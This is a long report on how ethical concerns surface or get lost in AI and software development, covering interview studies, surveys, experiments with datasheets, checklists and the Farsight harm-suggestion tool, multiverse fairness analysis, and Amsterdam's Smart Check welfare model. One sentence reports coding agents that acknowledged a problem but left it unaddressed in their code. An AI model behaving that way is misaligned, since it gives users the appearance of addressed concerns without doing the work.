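That standard of proof favours leaving things as they are. A company can measure lost engagement within days by testing a feature on some of its users, but harm outside the platform may take years to appear and may have many other causes. OpenAI's managers faced a similar imbalance when they weighed testers' unease against good test results for GPT-4o.

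Even after ethics staff won colleagues over, they could lose that support if a reorganisation separated them. James had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

People who pressed a concern also took a personal risk. Dave started the AI ethics work at a previous company, but left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to tell more senior people to stop the product, or become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who might feel more obliged to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported.

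### When social questions become technical tasks

Ethics staff may lack authority, and they may also disagree with engineers about what the problem is. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed gave engineers toolkits that show how well a model works for different groups of people. One recalled the engineers' response: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The toolkit had raised the question of how much worse a product may acceptably work for one group than for another. The engineers wanted a number to aim for, but often there was none to give them.

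A noticed problem can still go no further when a project is required to include ethics work. Researchers examined two large, federally funded American consortia for AI research in medicine, both of which had to include ethics specialists. They read the funding documents and interviewed 17 people, including ethicists, social scientists, computer scientists and an official at a funding agency. The documents called for "ethically sourced" data, but one ethicist said nobody knew what this meant. Some data scientists took ethics to mean removing bias from an algorithm, while a bioethicist also wanted to ask who had a say in how the project collected its data.

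One ethics team tried to set up a council of community members to advise on data collection. The council had to wait a year for its budget, and by then the project had started collecting data, so the council could not influence the earliest decisions. Nobody had rejected the idea that the community should have a say. But the project's leaders had a strong reason not to wait, because continued funding depended on meeting data collection targets, and no comparable target depended on the council.

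The same division affected other decisions. In one project, someone suggested smart contracts, programs that can automatically enforce conditions on how people use data. The lead researcher ruled them out after promising the funder to make the data completely open. Openness helps other scientists, but conditions can protect the people the data describe. The promise had therefore settled a value judgment before the whole team could discuss it.

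When an ethics team's proposal scored badly, funders also sometimes replaced the team with one from an unsuccessful application. The newcomers had to join projects they had not helped to design, with colleagues who had not chosen them. But ethics and technical work were not always divided in this way. One data scientist led ethics work through hackathons and said that it made participants more inclined to campaign for change.

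Expertise and good intentions may still not be enough when social research doesn't fit the way a laboratory works. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who worked on fair machine learning. They used the sociologist Joan Fujimura's finding that a research problem is "doable" only when the experiment, the laboratory and the outside world fit together. For example, a study of how people experience an algorithm needs a method, staff with the right skills and time, and funders and journals that value the result.

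One researcher wanted to know how users would perceive a system he and his colleagues were designing. Finding and interviewing users would have taken a lot of extra work, so he asked his colleagues to stand in for them. Colleagues can say whether a screen is confusing, but probably not what it is like to depend on the system's decision. Another professor sent doctoral students with no formal training in ethnography to do "short ethnographic studies" lasting several days at partner organisations.

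A third researcher had worked with a bank on a fair credit-scoring model. The team could have built several models, such as one predicting default within six months and another within a year, so that users could choose the period they preferred, but the bank could not afford to build and maintain them all. The prediction period is part of the choice of target, and it can matter a great deal to a borrower who will struggle for a few months and then recover. The bank had a legitimate reason to limit its costs, but doing so also affected which borrowers would look risky.

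### What the newer surveys and interviews add

Interviews with 10 or 20 people can show how a concern gets lost, but not how common this is. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, including managers, developers, testers and security specialists. Of the roughly 300 with experience developing AI, 68 percent said they "always" or "often" considered ethical principles in their work, and 12 percent said "rarely" or "never".

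These figures look much better than the interviews suggest, but the two can be consistent because someone may consider a principle every day without changing anything. Some written answers also resembled those of the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study. One manager wrote that the company built what clients required and could not control how they used it, and a security specialist wrote that other departments handled ethical concerns.

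The survey also asked 61 managers who was mainly responsible for following ethical principles. They could give more than one answer. Sixty-four percent named the development team, 64 percent named upper management, 43 percent named an ethics committee, and 43 percent named the legal department. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that when many roles share responsibility, it can become so diluted that nobody has to answer for a bad outcome, although sharing the work could also mean that several people check for problems.

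*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a dissertation that appeared online in 2026, draws on interviews with nine practitioners about their experience of bias in AI systems. Many said that their organisations did little to enforce ethical standards. They said they had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets, and that early intentions to design responsibly weakened as projects moved quickly under vague policies. Many wanted common rules from outside their companies.

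Answers like these are limited evidence. One AI researcher in Baldwin and colleagues' survey admitted to lying in the ethics statements that accompany research papers, and to always writing the same two sentences saying the work posed no risk. Only 12 researchers answered that question, so their answers cannot show how common the habit is, but anyone who merely counted ethics statements would have taken this person's as good practice. Hindsight can also mislead interviewees, as Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge, so an engineer who chose not to raise a concern may sincerely remember having had no chance to.

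People who agree to be interviewed may also differ from those who don't. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Most participants were ethics staff, who have an interest in attributing failures to a lack of support. Interviews about obstacles also yield stories of people who saw a problem and met resistance, but miss cases like CarCorp, where nobody saw an ethical question.

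### Awareness or power?

Practitioners may leave a problem alone because they don't recognise it or because they can't do anything about it. Training could help those who don't recognise the problem, but it would only frustrate someone who understands it and has no authority to fix it. Ruster's review of earlier research, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists the belief that technology is neutral and the lack of power to act as separate barriers, along with modularity and organisational culture.

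Baldwin and colleagues' survey does not settle whether power or awareness matters more. People's job roles accounted for only 2.9 percent of the variation in how familiar they were with ethical principles, but 15.5 percent of the variation in how often they considered them. The researchers conclude that the norms of a role shape behaviour more than they shape knowledge. The effect of roles may reflect differences in power, but roles also differ in their tasks, and nearly 85 percent of the variation in behaviour was among people in the same role. Familiarity with laws and official guidelines accounted for 17.4 percent, which suggests that awareness matters, although people who already care about ethics may be more likely to read the guidelines. The survey also measured how often people thought about principles, not whether they acted on them.

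Individual cases are more useful, because they show what a person knew and what that person could change.

| Person | Saw the problem? | Could do something about it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of the coeliac model | Yes | Yes | Stopped the project |
| Fisher's engineer, before the meetings | Not as a choice | Yes | Carried on with the messy material |
| James, the intern | Yes | No | The company went on putting engagement first |
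| The translation engineer | Yes, in general terms | Partly | Left it to the client |

Fisher's engineer lacked awareness, and regular conversations were enough to produce a change. More awareness would have made no difference to James. The translation engineer fits neither explanation well, because he knew about bias and could have tested his own demonstrations for it, but did not think that was his job. Widder and Nafus found that developers could recognise harm once they stepped outside their role as engineers, so a course on ethics might teach them little they didn't already know.

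In companies, the people who know about a problem are often not the people who can fix it. Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company, who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch or after one. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. That is a tiny sample, and Siva may have known more than he admitted. But if such managers are common, they are often unaware of problems that ethics staff have noticed but lack the power to fix.

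Better evidence comes from situations where pressure on a company changed. One computer scientist in Fahimi and colleagues' study said that a partner company became interested in fairness because of the law, and that companies had likewise ignored privacy until it was regulated. Another said that an insurer did not necessarily consider its models unfair but wanted to be ready for new rules, and perhaps to influence them. Information about fairness was already available, since researchers had been publishing on it for years, so the prospect of legal obligations seems to have made the difference. But these are two outsiders' impressions of their partners, and managers can also learn from a new law about problems they hadn't known of.

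Once somebody has raised a problem clearly, a lack of power or incentive explains inaction better than a lack of awareness. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Awareness matters more earlier, when a team picks a target or accepts a default threshold without seeing a value judgment in it. A stronger test would be to give some ethics teams the authority to delay a launch and compare their results with those of teams that could only advise, but none of these researchers had the chance to do that.

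### When it is right to leave the decision to others

Some engineers decline to settle a social question for a good reason: nobody elected them, and they may not share the views of the people their systems affect. Suppose a developer of the Allegheny tool had privately thought that missing a child in danger was 50 times as bad as a needless investigation. By the cost formula, that would justify investigating every family with a risk above about 2 percent. Families in the county would have had good grounds to object if the developer had built that opinion into the software.

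*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) sorts ethical questions by who should decide them and leaves engineers only those that don't belong to anyone else. These can still be important. For instance, if a client asks for a way to keep birds off a property, the team can compare the available methods on ethical grounds before building one, because it has the most influence over how the request is met.

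The engineers who asked for a threshold may have been making a reasonable request of this kind. They were turning a question about fairness into a number, but also asking someone else to say what counted as fair enough. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that legal standards would help, because individual employees were making difficult decisions that affected huge numbers of people. Fahimi and colleagues, however, warn that fixed standards could discourage computer scientists from working with other disciplines and with the communities their systems affect.

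Some deferrals are less convincing. One professor in Fahimi and colleagues' study thought computer scientists should deal with distortions in the data and leave "political" questions to others. But calling data distorted requires some idea of what undistorted data would look like. Someone who corrects arrest records for uneven policing has to judge how uneven it was, and people who disagree about policing are likely to disagree about the correction.

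Designers also cannot always leave a value question open. A legal scholar once explained to the NDN team how the American government wiretaps the internet, and the team debated whether its design should support current wiretapping law. Network engineers have no mandate to decide how easily the police can listen to everyone's conversations. But whatever they built would make wiretapping easier or harder, and lawmakers would find it difficult to change the architecture once people depended on it. The engineers could still have explained the options to legislators and the public before committing to one.

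Handing a decision to someone else works only if that person knows there is something to decide and can still change the outcome. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, the translation engineer was right that his client should decide how much bias to accept in a service it was about to launch. But the client needed to know how biased the translations were, and the engineer could have measured that, or at least told the client that he hadn't.

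## Whether documents, checklists and comparison tools help developers notice

Researchers have designed checklists, sets of cards, software that suggests possible harms, ways to compare many versions of a model, and standard documents that someone like the translation engineer could use to warn a client. These tools cost far less than putting a social scientist in a laboratory for twelve weeks, and researchers have tested a few in randomised experiments.

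### Datasheets

Datasheets for datasets are named after the documents that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The people who collected the data answer standard questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they selected and cleaned it, and whether the people in it consented. The aim is to give engineers elsewhere information they couldn't get from the files themselves before they decide whether to train a model on the data.

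Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether engineers notice more when they have a document to consult. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops for software that would find faces in its security footage, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately chosen a sample that was mostly men (71 percent) and mostly people who looked white (89 percent).

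Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. Participants spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they planned the job. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

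| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without any prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In answer to a general question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

In the datasheet group, 64 percent noticed an issue unprompted, compared with 33 percent of the group without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that datasheets help, because if they made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in five. Of the seven people in the datasheet group who noticed an issue, only four were reading the datasheet when they raised their first one. The other three were looking at the photographs or the client's request, which both groups had.

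All 12 people without a datasheet could name an ethical issue by the end of the interview, so they knew enough to recognise one, but most had no reason to think about it while they worked. They may have been unusually alert to this issue because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

One engineer joked while reading the datasheet about how little of it mattered to the task. The engineer then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another engineer found the datasheet's existence somewhat reassuring because it suggested that somebody had already discussed the concerns, but kept reading critically.

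Participants who noticed the same problem often wanted different solutions. Some thought the faces should match the shops' customers, while others wanted them to match the American population or to include equal numbers from each group. They also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. One engineer, who had a datasheet, preferred too many false alarms to a missed thief. Another, who didn't have one, asked whether recovering a $500 ring was worth a call to the police that might put someone's life at risk.

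All four people who suggested finding a different dataset had datasheets. Boyd thinks knowing more about where the data came from may have given them the confidence to reject it. In a real company, they would still have had to persuade a manager to pay for new data.

### A checklist and a code of ethics

A checklist gives a team questions and tasks rather than facts about its data. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues describe a fairness checklist they designed with 48 practitioners. It covers a project from the first idea until after launch. Early on, the team considers who the system could harm and how. Later, it has to define fairness and test the system against that definition.

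The researchers concluded that a checklist could turn the improvised efforts of a few committed people into a normal procedure and strengthen the position of an employee who wanted to raise a concern. That might have helped the ethics staff who had to win over one team at a time. But the study was about designing a checklist and did not measure whether teams that used one noticed more value questions.

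Codes of ethics are more general. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this directly with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 dilemmas, several of which came from developers' questions on an online forum.

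The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, developers could copy data to a personal hard drive to work on at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84 percent chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't.

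The people who had seen the code were slightly more willing to cheat, at 43 percent compared with 38 percent. With groups of this size, though, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, which may have had some of the same effect as the code. And the researchers had already identified each dilemma and written it out, so their experiment tested how people decide, not whether they notice there is something to decide.

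McNamara and colleagues did find that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that a vivid example from the news may influence developers more than a list of principles. But the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

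### Reminders, advice and better data

The largest of these experiments tested whether reminders and advice change the software itself. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 programmers, most of them on an intensive machine learning course and 60 working as freelancers. Each had to build a model to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. The researchers then applied the models to 20,000 people whose real test scores they knew.

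The researchers divided the programmers at random into four groups. One group received training data with a realistic flaw in how people came to be in the sample, similar to the one in the coeliac model. The other three groups received better data or some form of help.

| What the programmers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flawed data | This was the comparison group |
| Better data | Predictions were less biased |
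| Flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | Predictions were more accurate, but mainly because the errors varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the flaw | Programmers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the models were worse than with the reminder alone |

The reminder seems to have made people more careful in general without helping them fix the problem it was about. The programmers who understood the technical advice may already have been better programmers, so their success doesn't show that the advice would help everyone who understood it. The workshop paper gives only the direction of these effects and leaves their size to a longer manuscript.

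Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data arose because programmers who had it spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives. A company that asks its engineers to watch for bias but gives them poor data may therefore get less effort from them as well as worse predictions.

The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minority groups or programmers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias produced less biased models. However, two men's errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. On this evidence, a mixed team has an advantage because its members make different mistakes, and a manager shouldn't expect any one of them to notice bias for the others.

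### Software that suggests harms

Many people now build AI applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for an existing language model. They include designers, writers and lawyers who have never trained a model, and they may have a working prototype within an hour. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool developed at Google for people prototyping this way. It displays a warning symbol beside the prompt. Clicking the symbol brings up news reports about related AI failures, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. Another screen arranges the uses and harms as a tree, which branches from each use to the people it affects and then to the ways it could hurt them. Users can edit the tree or add to it.

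The researchers first spoke to ten Google employees who wrote prompts. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms at this stage, while three of the four with such expertise did.

They then ran an experiment with 42 other employees. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, unaided, the harms that an email summariser might cause. Participants then used one of three aids to think about software that detects toxic comments. Fourteen used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version, and 14 used a document that combined a Microsoft guide with a published list of 20 types of harm. Finally, everyone worked unaided again on an article summariser.

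People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first (Cohen's *d* = 1.21), and people who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more (*d* = 1.27). Both effects are very large. The group with the document listed 0.14 fewer, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

A longer list of harms is not necessarily a better one. Seven raters, who didn't know which tool each participant had used, judged how likely and how severe the harms were. Their average ratings did not change significantly after participants used any of the three tools. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the ratings could easily have failed to show a real difference in quality.

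Some of that disagreement was probably about values, which more careful estimates of likelihood can't settle. For example, participants argued over whether a maths tutoring app harms students who don't use it and fall behind. Some thought this crucial, while others thought a product could not be responsible for people who had never used it.

The participants' accounts of their own thinking are more informative than the ratings. At first, most of them looked for ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more of them started from who would use the software and for what. Farsight sometimes suggested that an HR department might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants, which surprised participants. A developer who has only thought about hiding rude comments can't choose a sensible threshold for rejecting applicants.

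The final task came in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the habit lasted. Wang and colleagues also didn't follow anyone's prototype to see whether it changed. However, one participant said the list of harms would make them reconsider whether to continue with the feature at all.

### Cards for health and care teams

Farsight's users worked alone, whereas card methods make people with different jobs discuss the same problem. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka designed 11 cards for health and social care organisations that use predictive models. Each card describes one kind of problem, such as "Mismatched Objectives" or "Value Conflicts", and includes an example from a care service and some questions. A group places the cards on a chart by how likely and how severe each problem would be, then plans what to do about the worst.

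The researchers tried this with 26 people at two English organisations, a council's adult social services department and a network of family doctors' practices. Participants included managers, data scientists and care staff. The study had no comparison group, and the lead researcher already had a long relationship with both organisations. Only 11 people gave interviews, two of them from the doctors' network. The study can therefore show what some participants found useful, but not how much more they noticed than they would have in an ordinary meeting.

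Participants mostly valued what they learned from each other. A data analyst had never considered that social workers were already swamped with reports and that the model would add more. At the doctors' network, a staff member working on the deployment sat down for the first time with clinicians who used the tool and was surprised by their criticisms.

The chart contained a hidden value judgment. A data scientist said that some people might have taken "severity" to mean damage to the project, and others damage to the organisation's reputation. Neither meaning includes harm to the people receiving care. Reinmund and colleagues recommend that a group agree on a scale before it starts, which would at least reveal this disagreement.

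Time was another difficulty. The council's staff got through all 11 cards in 105 minutes and chose remedies. The doctors' network got through only three cards and had no time to choose remedies, and one participant said the exercise "just kind of got everyone riled up and then went away". Two people at the council later said they had discussed the chosen remedies in other meetings.

The council's staff had picked those remedies from a ready-made list, and most of those interviewed said this limited their thinking. The researchers have since changed the method so that participants write down eight of their own ideas in eight minutes before seeing the list. They have not yet tried the new version in a workshop.

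### Comparing many versions of a system

People look harder at their work when the result surprises them. In a randomised experiment, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a coding task in which it was easy to make a particular mistake. The mistake would produce an expected result for some applicants and an unexpected one for others. Applicants were almost 20 percent more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected.

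A model that performs as its builders hoped may therefore get too little scrutiny. Multiverse analysis can still surprise them by showing how different the results would have been if they had made other reasonable choices. The team lists its choices and the plausible options for each, builds a system for every combination, and compares the outcomes. Psychologists developed the method to check whether a published result depended on how the researchers had prepared their data.

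In an invented example based on the earlier patient model, 500 of the 10,000 patients had an avoidable admission last year, 400 of them in town and 100 in the countryside, where medical records have more gaps. The team could predict either total cost or avoidable admissions, set the threshold to enrol 200, 300 or 400 patients, and either leave out patients with incomplete records or fill the gaps with estimates. These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible systems. The table shows how many of the 500 patients each system would have enrolled in time, with the number of rural patients in brackets.

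| Target | Incomplete records | 200 places | 300 places | 400 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Left out | 90 (6) | 125 (8) | 155 (10) |
| Total cost | Filled in | 90 (12) | 126 (16) | 156 (20) |
| Avoidable admissions | Left out | 110 (10) | 150 (14) | 185 (18) |
| Avoidable admissions | Filled in | 111 (24) | 152 (32) | 186 (40) |

The number of rural patients reached ranges from 6 to 40. The team can average the results for each option to find out which choices matter most.

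| Choice | Option | All patients reached | Rural patients reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Total cost | 124 | 12 |
| | Avoidable admissions | 149 | 23 |
| Threshold | 200 places | 100 | 13 |
| | 300 places | 138 | 18 |
| | 400 places | 171 | 22 |
| Incomplete records | Left out | 136 | 11 |
| | Filled in | 137 | 24 |

The threshold has the biggest effect on the total, and the managers who pay for the nurses already know they have to decide it. Filling the gaps in incomplete records adds only one patient to the total, but it reaches 13 more rural patients and 12 fewer in town. Because the total barely changes, this choice can look like a detail for an analyst to settle while cleaning the data. Someone responsible for how the service shares out its care should make it instead, and be able to explain it to the patients in town.

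The effects of these choices also depend on each other. Filling the gaps adds 8 rural patients on average if the model predicts cost, but 18 if it predicts admissions. A team that tested the two changes separately would not see this, much as OpenAI missed the combined effect of its changes to GPT-4o.

Engineers can settle a choice themselves if it hardly changes any outcome that people care about, but somebody first has to decide which outcomes to count. If the team had counted only the total, it would have left the treatment of incomplete records to the analyst. Counting avoidable admissions also favours the models that predict them, and a finance director who counted money saved might rank the 12 systems differently. The grid also cannot include an option that nobody thought of.

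In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) ran a much larger analysis, using American census data to predict who had public health insurance. They varied nine choices, including whether to leave out race, how to group people's ages and where to set the threshold. This produced 61,440 systems. For each one, they calculated the true positive rate and the false positive rate for every racial group, and used the largest gap between any two groups on either rate as the score. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

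The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly related to how well the systems predicted (correlations of 0.15 and 0.19 on two measures), so a developer could often have chosen a fairer system without losing accuracy. The most influential choice was how to divide the data between training and testing, where few developers would expect a fairness problem. It accounted for 38 percent of the variation in fairness by itself and another 31 percent in combination with the threshold.

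But a large spread doesn't always mean that a value is at stake. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01 percent of the data, and the measure uses the widest gap between any two groups, so a few people could have changed some of the scores a lot. In that case the team needs a steadier measure or more data before it asks anyone to weigh one group's interests against another's.

Simson and colleagues also tested each finished model in 28 ways without changing it, varying whose records they included and whether they combined the smaller racial groups. For 95 percent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.64 on the original test and a perfect 0 on another. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient test, which the researchers call "fairness hacking". They recommend publishing the results of the whole analysis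 and warn teams not to simply pick the combination with the best score.

That warning may be hard to follow. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on choosing targets, people who saw a ranking by performance drifted from the goal without seeming to realise it, and teams looking at a grid of 12 or 61,440 scores face the same temptation. Simson and colleagues worked only with data, so their study can't show what a real team would do with the results. The amount of computing needed is a smaller obstacle, because a random 1 percent of the combinations identified almost exactly the same important choices as the full set. Simson and colleagues also think listing the choices and the alternatives is worthwhile even if a team never builds the other systems.

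### When the tools become box-ticking

A common objection to all these tools is that people will fill in the form and carry on as before. Some evidence supports this, though most of it is indirect. Studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that the statements about possible harms in NeurIPS papers repeatedly covered the same few topics, such as privacy and bias, and often lacked specifics or any plan for reducing the harm. One researcher in Baldwin and colleagues' survey always submitted the same two sentences.

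Repetition seems to be part of the cause. Research on computer security has found that people stop paying attention to warnings they see too often, so designers vary how the warnings look or make users respond to them. Boyd expects people to answer "no" out of habit when a question appears on every form, and suggests asking it at irregular intervals instead. That is a sensible guess, but Boyd's participants saw the datasheet only once, and the people in the experiment who used Farsight did so only once, so neither study can show the effect of repeated use.

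How much a form helps also depends on whether people have to change anything in the system or can leave the form to someone else, as students at the phone-sensing laboratory largely did. A checklist item such as "consider the effects of the threshold" is easy to tick. It would be harder to fake an item that required the team to report how many patients each of three thresholds would miss and to name the manager who chose among them. The same applies to legally required assessments.

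A language model can draft a convincing datasheet or list of harms in seconds. Farsight uses this ability, but participants in its experiment had to pick out the harms they agreed with and would report to their managers. Many stopped to work out why the model had suggested something, and this led them to think of further harms. Without that step, careful wording may change nothing. In many of Zhang and Coston's tests, coding agents acknowledged a problem but did not address it in their code.

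Pressure to look responsible can also make a carefully completed document less useful. The engineer who became uncomfortable while reading Boyd's datasheet was reacting to an admission that nobody had studied the effects on the people in the photographs. A company worried about its reputation might have replaced that answer with a paragraph about its commitment to privacy, and the engineer might have read it without concern.

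## Review, consultation and pilots before launch

A datasheet or a list of harms still leaves the choice with whoever reads it. Some organisations go further and put the choice to people outside the technical team, such as patients, benefit recipients or a review board. This helps only if those people are shown the relevant choice while the team can still change it. Academics reviewed the Allegheny tool before its launch, for example, but never examined a particular threshold.

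### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first check. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

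Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal over which it resigned in 2021. Amsterdam gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw several versions of its model, and ran the journalists' tests on the city's own data. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and, in more technical detail, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

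The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The labels recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, a judgement the city admitted was open to interpretation.

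The team then had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports compared four definitions, using the results of the city's first model.

| Question | Name of the measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the model flag? | Statistical parity | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of the people it flags, what share did nothing that needed investigating? | False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
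| Of the people who did nothing that needed investigating, what share does it flag? | False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate and against all other applicants on the other three measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in its view, that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

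People who share the city's concern for the wrongly investigated could still disagree with this choice. The figures imply that 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of the Dutch applicants had done nothing that needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition. But a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 35 percent chance of being investigated, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant. Equalising the false positive rate would have protected these individuals equally, but a larger share of Dutch applicants than of non-Dutch applicants would then have been investigated needlessly.

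### What the residents' council could change

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer facts about each applicant and to exclude age. But members doubted whether the city should score applicants at all. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one of them, Anke van der Vliet, told the journalists.

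After six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered an algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

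Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. The members also could not speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 recipients, some of whom might have welcomed the promise of fewer investigations. But the council had raised a legitimate question that no adjustment to the model could answer. Bachmann and colleagues' list of the points at which the public could influence a system begins with whether anyone should build it for that use. Amsterdam had already spent two years on the project when it consulted the council on the design.

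The city informed elected councillors even later, in March 2023, the month it had scheduled the pilot to start. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were "being informed" and had no vote.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The council had to judge the plan without any test results. The first results came in May 2022, two months after the council's letter, when the city tried the model on recent applications without affecting the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

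The team tried to correct the model's bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, investigators found problems with 50 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. A common formula gives these weights:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
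| Western, no problem found | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.917 | 55 |
| Non-Western, no problem found | 40 | 1.125 | 45 |

With the weights applied, the model learns from data in which both groups have problems at the same rate. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Western applicants, the weights help correct that bias. If the difference was real, the weights make the model less accurate to share the burden more evenly. The past investigations can't show which is true, because the investigators produced the labels.

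After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that it might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The journalists found bias against parents, which the city hadn't checked for. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap.

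The city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 to find out whether it was unbiased and whether it did better than caseworkers. The model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, so the bias had reversed.

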